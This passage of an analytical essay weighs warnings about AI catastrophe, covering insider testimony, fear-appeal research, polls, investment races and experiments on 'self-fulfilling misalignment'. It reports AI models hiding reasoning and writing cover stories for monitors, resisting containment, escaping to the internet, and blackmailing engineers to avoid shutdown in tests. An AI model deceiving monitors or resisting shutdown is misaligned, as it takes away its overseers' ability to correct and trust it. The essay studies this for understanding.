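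Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause scepticism. This is plausible for the off switch, since someone who learns why an AI system might resist being switched off has a specific reason to doubt that the switch will always work. But concern could also come first, if researchers who already fear AI read safety papers and pick up the vocabulary while those who find the subject silly don't. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of homeopathy are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but that isn't evidence that it works.

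A few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about AI risk as part of their job, may also account for much of the correlation. Every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field ran an experiment that could help separate the two readings. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI for comparison. If knowledge raises concern, the warnings should have raised it more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. That counts a little against his own interpretation, though people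 learn little from a few minutes of reading, and only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text. Randomly assigning students to a full course on AI safety or a course on something else would be a much better test.

Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond to his survey. He also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. A sceptic can therefore reply that the most worried people know less than others about how real systems work.

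### What a biased witness is worth

A motive can weaken testimony without making it false, as when a mechanic who earns money on every repair says a car needs one. Samrat X and Sharma point out that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone *and* that AI may kill everyone.

Suppose an insider would voice alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Hearing that alarm should then double a reader's odds that the danger is real. A reader who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and one insider's alarm raises them to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%.

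Marketing, selection and conformity matter because they could raise the 0.4 probability of an alarm when there is no danger. If they raise it to 0.7, the same alarm increases the reader's estimate of the danger from 5% to only 5.7%. Similarly, if an investor would call the warnings overblown with probability 0.9 when there is no danger and 0.7 when there is, the investor's dismissal lowers the reader's estimate from 5% to 3.9%.

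Hearing from more insiders helps, but how much depends on whether they form their views independently. The table uses the original 0.8 and 0.4 and shows the reader's final probability when every insider voices alarm.

| How the insiders form their views | Two insiders | Ten insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 17.4% | 98.2% |
| After the first, each has an even chance of just repeating the first one's view | 11.9% | 50.3% |
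| After the first, each always repeats the first one's view | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Alarm among ten employees of one company would not make most people 98% sure of a catastrophe, nor should it. Even if the employees never discuss the subject, they have seen the same models and internal tests. If those tests are misleading, all ten may be wrong for the same reason.

Silence is also evidence. In this example, an insider stays silent with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so after one alarm and one silence, the reader's estimate that the danger is real is 3.4%, lower than where she started. Real employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs or their shares, which makes their silence less informative, but the number of people who could have spoken and didn't still matters.

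### Coxon, the share sale and the anonymous employees

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees' equity vests only after six. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, and the temporary ban he suggested would be unlikely to help the company's value.

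Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but he could still be mistaken, and he could have got his fears from the people he worked with. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That concession weakened his case against the company, so it is a reason to trust his account of what he saw there.

A resignation alone is very weak evidence of danger. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of quitting in alarm in a given year even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them does so is more than 99%. What Coxon reported matters much more than his departure, as does the fact that senior colleagues agreed with him when they could have stayed silent.

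Those colleagues worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, including 23.6 million sold by existing holders. Those holders were the seven founders, who received about $280 million each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The founders therefore had a lot of money at stake, but it's less clear whether this encouraged or discouraged warnings. A warning that AI is immensely powerful might attract investors, but a promise to slow down should put them off. When trading opened, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe.

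That promise requires no sacrifice until it delays a product. ABC News also cites a report by the non-profit evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The prospectus is also weak evidence of sincerity. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, was struck that it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

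Private opinions are a better test of the charge that the warnings are marketing. If the public warnings were only a sales pitch, employees who spoke anonymously should sound calmer than their bosses, but Mills's November report found the opposite. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

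Anonymous sources gain no fame, but readers can't tell how many of them had seen the tests themselves and how many had only heard about them from others. A reporter who looks for worried employees will also find them more easily than contented ones. Two dozen such sources are therefore much weaker evidence than two dozen independent witnesses.

The sources' most useful testimony is about the models' behavior. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outside evaluators could check these claims without agreeing on a p(doom). Neither company denied them in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us". A company that cared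 only about its share price would have little reason to tell investors that its products may be late.

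## Do warnings about AI frighten, distract or mislead the public?

Even a sincere and well-founded warning can do harm. Critics usually object that warnings leave people distressed or paralysed, draw attention away from the damage AI already does, or push a few people to violence.

### Fear and action

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The best-known theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* applies to alcohol. According to the model, frightened people try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something effective about it. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear, for example by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung might phone a helpline, or might dismiss the photograph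 as propaganda. An *efficacy statement* tells people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, which makes the smoker more likely to phone.

Coxon's posts fit the critics' worry well, because the only remedy they suggested was a ban that governments would have to impose.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group.

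The messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, and when they described the threat as severe and likely to affect the reader personally. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, but results varied a lot between experiments. In one with 555 participants, the frightening message made no difference without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large difference with one (0.81).

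*Threatening communication* used a stricter test, including only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. So researchers disagree about whether frightening people without offering a remedy does a little good or none. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that these messages can provoke defensive reactions, such as avoidance and resistance, as well as useful action.

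Evidence about behaviour is scarce even in health research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Critics are right that fear appeals frighten people. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation. But the researchers mostly measured fear to check that their messages were frightening enough, so the results don't show whether the fear lasted or harmed anyone.

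### Can these results apply to extinction?

Health messages usually ask people to protect themselves, for instance by getting a vaccine, but nobody can avert an AI catastrophe alone. A worried reader can vote, sign a petition or write to a legislator, though one person's action will almost never decide the outcome. An AI warning therefore can't honestly give the general public a strong assurance that acting on it will make a difference, and health research suggests that a warning without one will have little effect.

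The same warning could work much better on a legislator or an AI executive, who can do something about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals are more effective when they recommend a one-time action than a repeated one, which favors warnings that ask people to sign a petition over those that ask them to diet.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), are advocates who want the public to demand stronger AI policy. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last.

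This is a reason for campaigners to be cautious, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction paralyses anyone. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked could still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, and choosing a message in a survey takes less effort than contacting a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive. This explanation comes from terror management theory, which describes how people cope with mortality. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found support for none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues' other suggestion, that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover, seems more plausible. It fits the finding that messages work better when people think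 the threat could affect them.

### What the polls show

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An earlier YouGov survey found that 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race.

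The 32-point difference doesn't show that Coxon frightened anyone. More people will agree that something "could potentially threaten" humanity than that it "will" end it, and YouGov asked about technology in general. Changes over time are meaningful only when pollsters repeat the same question, as Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* did.

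| Share of Americans who are or believe | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

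The biggest increase in public concern about AI in Pew Research Center's polling came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came into wide use and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The poll can't separate the effect of the statement from that of ChatGPT. The level of concern then stayed the same through three more years of warnings.

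YouGov's results are also hard to explain by warnings alone. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives, although the best-known warnings reached both groups. Liberals may have found the warnings more believable, or they may have come to distrust AI for other reasons.

Another question in the Quinnipiac University Poll offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for September. On that question, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. This counts against a general rise in alarm, but people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. YouGov, however, titled a report on its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Some of that rise may predate Coxon, since YouGov (2025) had already found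 growing concern about AI ending the human race.

People can also tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI without being distressed by it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

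These voters may be suppressing their fear, as a supporter of the paralysis theory could argue, but they may also expect extinction to be far off, think that nothing can prevent it, or not take the belief very seriously. An experiment would be more informative than another poll. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning or an ordinary technology story, then ask about their sleep, mood and political activity several weeks later.

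Polls about remedies don't suggest that the public is paralysed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But agreeing with a policy in a poll takes no effort, so these answers show preferences rather than action.

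Jain's result suggests that many people hold a stronger belief about the danger of AI than most of those who warn about it. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and Hubinger's "above 10%" is well below "likely". The poll can't show whether voters misunderstood such warnings, got the idea from films or came to it on their own.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

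Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whether or not tech executives sincerely believe their warnings, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

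Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and political deepfakes, and cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's view that claims about extinction may obscure such dangers, even unintentionally. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar complaint from a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

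The argument that AI warnings distract the public works only if talk of extinction makes people pay less attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in that argument. For example, critics say the talk increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. Companies also have reasons to care about those harms, which can damage their brands.

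The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei's warnings feed opposition to data centres, which is nearly the opposite of Lennard's complaint. Both could be partly right if warnings make people more hostile to AI in general while politicians spend their time on the most dramatic danger.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items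 in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

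In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that setting.

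This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. But it can't show what happens after months of such headlines. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

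Researchers could test whether warnings distract institutions by counting articles, grants and bills on present harms before and after a surge of warnings. The evidence from the 2023 surge is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These examples show that the warnings did not take over the agenda completely. They may still have drawn some attention away from present harms, because nobody knows what the summit, the order or the foundations would have done without the warnings.

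Ball also argues that warnings can mislead people about who is responsible. Many reports said the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company lacked proper security.

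His criticism is useful whether or not extinction is a real danger. A model can both pursue an aim its developers didn't intend and escape because they were careless. A report needs to cover both, because leaving out the company's mistakes makes the incident sound like a natural disaster, and the model's behaviour is the reason the company needed better security.

### Violence by people who fear AI

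In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old and said he had been carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. If their account is right, a belief about AI risk was part of his motive, but that doesn't show which warnings he had read or whether he would have attacked someone over another cause.

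A single case is almost no evidence of how often such beliefs lead to violence. If Jain's 27% is accurate, about 46 million of the roughly 170 million registered voters in the United States think AI is likely to cause extinction. Even ten attackers among them would be one in 4.6 million. News organisations also report an attack but not the millions of people who read the same warning and did nothing or joined a lawful campaign.

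When a message reaches more than a hundred million people, it can lead to victims even if only a tiny fraction of them turn violent, so people who warn about AI have good reason to condemn violence explicitly. But judging every warning by the worst thing a reader might do would also rule out warnings about climate change, abortion or war. To find out whether AI warnings are unusually dangerous, researchers would have to compare attacks linked to them with attacks linked to other causes that have similar numbers of committed believers.

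### How to word a warning

Research on fear gives little reason to hide how bad a catastrophe would be. Describing a severe threat makes a message more effective, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no evidence that highly frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. A warning causes needless fear when it makes the danger seem more certain or closer than the speaker believes, or leaves out what people could do about it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% should give that number and the period it covers rather than say that AI "will kill us all".

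The action a speaker recommends should suit the audience. A speaker can ask legislators to require outside tests, and ask everyone else to tell their representatives they want these tests. Politicians pay more attention to an issue when many voters raise it, and a speaker can say so, but it would be dishonest to promise that one letter will save humanity.

Messages about jobs and children did better in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, so campaigners may be tempted to use those instead. That is fine if they are worried about jobs and children, but if their real fear is extinction, it hides their reasons from the people they want to persuade. Stories about present harms can mislead too. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are, yet they recommend using vivid stories like this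 regardless of how common the harm is. A speaker who uses one should also say how common the harm is, if that is known.

Hubinger's warning could be as frank as the original and still give readers more useful information: "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. The danger comes mainly from systems that companies haven't built yet, and many forecasters think the risk is much smaller. My employer and its competitors are choosing to build those systems, and Congress could require independent safety tests first."

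## Can warnings help bring about the danger they describe?

Warnings could make an AI catastrophe more likely in two ways. People who hear that AI will be immensely powerful may invest in it or hurry to build it before a rival does. And a language model trained on many accounts of hostile AI may learn to act like the AI they describe.

### Does alarm attract money?

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responds to a television interview with Coxon. He accepts that Coxon and his former colleagues are sincere, but he thinks the net effect of a decade of "Doomer" talk has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever someone screams that AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

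Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise argue that extinction talk can help sell AI. A warning could have this effect whatever the speaker's motives.

The best evidence for Marcus comes from the companies' origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take superintelligence seriously and now among the most pessimistic about it, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014, and OpenAI's founders feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Concern about who would control AI therefore helped create OpenAI, and concern about safety later led to Anthropic. Both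 companies are now among Google's main rivals.

This history doesn't fit the claim perfectly. Hagey (2025) notes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so some of his early influence may have come from enthusiasm rather than alarm. Fear of a monopoly is also different from fear of extinction, and other people might have founded similar companies anyway.

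The evidence from recent investment is weaker. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, two months after Coxon's posts, so the alarm evidently didn't scare investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) describes investors who watch sales and costs. Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after its search advertising grew more slowly than predicted, while Anthropic had won business customers with its coding tools. KQED describes a cycle in which promises of innovation and disruption bring in investment, which creates more hype, but companies can make such promises without mentioning extinction.

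Calls for restraint may even put investors off. The Nasdaq share index fell 147 points on 14 September after AI executives called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). That is a small drop for an index in the tens of thousands, and a call to slow down isn't the same as a warning of extinction. A better test of Marcus's claim would compare how much money AI companies raised in the weeks after prominent warnings and in other weeks, allowing for new products and sales figures.

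### Rivalry and restraint

A warning about a weapon can start a race to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The letter helped persuade the United States to start building its own, though Germany never came close to building one. But warnings can also make people stop. In 1974 leading biologists warned that some gene-splicing experiments might be hazardous, and researchers put them on hold until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year.

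Einstein's letter described a weapon that would help whoever built it, while the biologists described an accident that could hurt anyone, including the people in the laboratory. Warnings about AI often contain both messages, and their effect depends on which one the audience believes.

Suppose a government values being first to build a powerful AI at 10 points. It puts the chance of losing control of the system at 1% and counts that outcome as a loss of 200 points. Building the system then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200, or 7.9. A warning that convinces the government only of AI's power might raise the value of being first to 50 points and the expected value to 47.5. If the warning also convinces the government that the chance of losing control is 20%, the expected value falls to zero.

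Even then, a government that expects a rival to build the system may see little point in holding back, because it would face the danger either way. Coxon said researchers at competing companies reason like this. A warning is therefore more likely to lead to restraint if it comes with a way for rivals to stop together.

There is little sign that warnings drive the rivalry between the United States and China. David Sacks dismisses Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering but still worries about falling behind China, so people can want to win the race without believing it could end in extinction.

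Warnings have led to some restraint in AI, but not much. Fear of misuse delayed the full release of GPT-2, and concern about catastrophic risks helped to produce California's SB 53. More ambitious appeals failed. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on AI more powerful than GPT-4. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that the moratorium had still not happened when executives and researchers signed the statement on extinction that May. More than a year later, Fortune (2024) observed that none of the tech leaders who signed appeared to have slowed down. The strongest point in Marcus's favour is that people worried about AI have so far had more success starting AI companies than slowing them.

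### How a model could learn from stories about hostile AI

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict how a story about a computer facing shutdown will continue, it has to learn what such computers usually do, and in science fiction they often fight back. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. But in situations this training didn't cover, the model may behave like the AIs described in its pretraining text. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

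Anthropic thinks this happened to Claude. In fictional test scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared Claude to act on its own with software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

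*Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports Anthropic's simpler explanation, that the behaviour came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues, however, consider the gap in training as important as the stories, because better training could have stopped the model from falling back on them.

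The kind of character in a story may matter too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about people. As assistants, the models picked up the habits of helpful characters, who resembled them, rather than those of dismissive ones. If the same is true of stories about AI, a story about a murderous robot might influence an assistant less than one about a polite helper with a secret plan.

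### The Tice experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which makes them far smaller than leading models. Each read about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the material about AI differed:

- One model read ordinary text, mostly from the web.
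- For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with other text.
- A third read the ordinary text plus invented articles, papers and stories about AI systems that behave badly. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The last read the ordinary text plus a similar amount of invented material about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

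The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

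| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which is good evidence that such text affects behaviour. But the filter removed nearly all text about AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from warnings rather than from films, novels or product reviews.

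The extra accounts of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions, each of which matched an average of almost 2,800 documents the model had read, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so even this model showed no overall preference for the misaligned action.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same training in conversation and safety. Afterwards, the model trained on extra negative accounts made *fewer* misaligned choices than the ordinary one. They suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. This reversal isn't dependable, because some models trained on the negative accounts only late in pretraining remained worse than the ordinary one. The benefit of the positive accounts lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless,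 the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The experiment has important limits. The models only had to choose an action, not carry it out, and Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once. They also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach models to reason, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

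### Results from larger models

OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini and did include that kind of training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares a version that read the positive accounts, one that read the negative accounts and one that read neither. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On all but two of the more realistic chat tests, the positive and negative versions behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. One exception was a blackmail test, in which the version that had read positive accounts behaved better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

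Anthropic had more success with different material. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. This supports adding good examples, but it doesn't show how much harm the bad ones had done.

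Later training can also override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion parameters in an imaginary shipping business. One model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and was then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the researchers later made it choose between the charter and profit, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. In a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, a similar replacement cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. Developers therefore have a good chance of undoing bad expectations that a model has picked up from its reading,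 but they can't count on good ones surviving careless training.

The most worrying result comes from a fishing game in which five AI agents share a lake. The remaining fish double each month up to a limit, so the stock lasts only if nobody takes too many. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Tice and colleagues' accounts of misaligned AI and put one copy in a group with four ordinary agents. Only 5 of 15 such groups still had fish after 12 months, compared with all five groups of ordinary agents and 14 of 15 groups in which the added model was instead trained on text about people using AI to help others. However, the model trained on misaligned AI hardly ever planned to deceive the others and often described its own catch as cooperative, so it wasn't acting out a story about a scheming machine.

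### What this means for people who warn

One writer has almost no influence on a model. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of negative accounts. A 1,000-word essay is roughly 1,300 tokens, so matching that amount would take more than four million essays. If AI researchers stopped publishing warnings, models would still be trained on decades of science fiction, and legislators and the public would lose information they need.

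Developers have better options than asking people to stop publishing warnings. They can filter the training text or add examples of AI behaving well, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment adding examples worked much better. Adding them lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout. After further training, the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples were used throughout. Many of the examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model can learn about both the danger and good conduct from the same text. It may still make sense to filter out details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help the model detect when someone is watching.

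The self-fulfilling misalignment argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is imaginary. If training on text about hostile AI can make a model hostile, developers can create a hostile model by accident, which is much of what the warnings are about.

Writers can do more about the effect on investors and governments. A warning that dwells on how much power AI will give its owner encourages them to race to build it. Writers can give them less reason to race by explaining why the builder would be in danger too, and what rivals could agree to do about it.

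## Do the present limits of AI rule out a catastrophe soon?

A model that picked up hostile habits from its training text would do little harm if it couldn't plan, do research or break into computers. Many critics think today's AI is so limited that nobody needs to fear a catastrophe in the next few years. Their argument has three premises:

1. Today's AI lacks a certain ability, such as good judgement about open-ended problems.
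2. An AI catastrophe would require that ability.
3. No AI system will have the ability by the date given in the warning.

If the last two premises are true, there will be no AI catastrophe by that date, whether or not the first premise is true. AI's present weakness matters only as evidence that the ability will be slow to arrive, and to judge that, a critic also has to know how fast AI is improving. Similarly, a river that is a metre below the top of a flood wall will reach the top in 20 hours if it rises 5 centimetres an hour, but in 5 hours if it rises 20, so its current level alone isn't enough to predict when it will flood.

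Ruling out a catastrophe also takes a lot of confidence. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that a catastrophe would require the missing ability, and 90% sure that AI won't have it by 2036. The two doubts could add up to 20%, so the argument alone shows only that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by then is at least 80%. The chance of catastrophe could be lower than 20%, since AI could gain the ability and do no great harm. But to refute Hubinger's "above 10%", the critic has to be more confident in the two claims or find further reasons.

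### Reasons to expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider extinction estimates to be guesses, give the most developed argument that AI will change the world slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They distinguish *invention* (new methods, such as language models), *innovation* (products that use those methods) and *adoption* (people's decisions to use the products). Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in society, and they expect the transformation to take decades. They also reject the idea of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The business scholar Amar Bhidé had made a similar argument from the history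 of steam engines, aeroplanes and antibiotics in *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone whose median date for transformative AI is 2050 can also think, without contradiction, that it has a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, so a reader could accept the whole essay and still worry about the next ten years.

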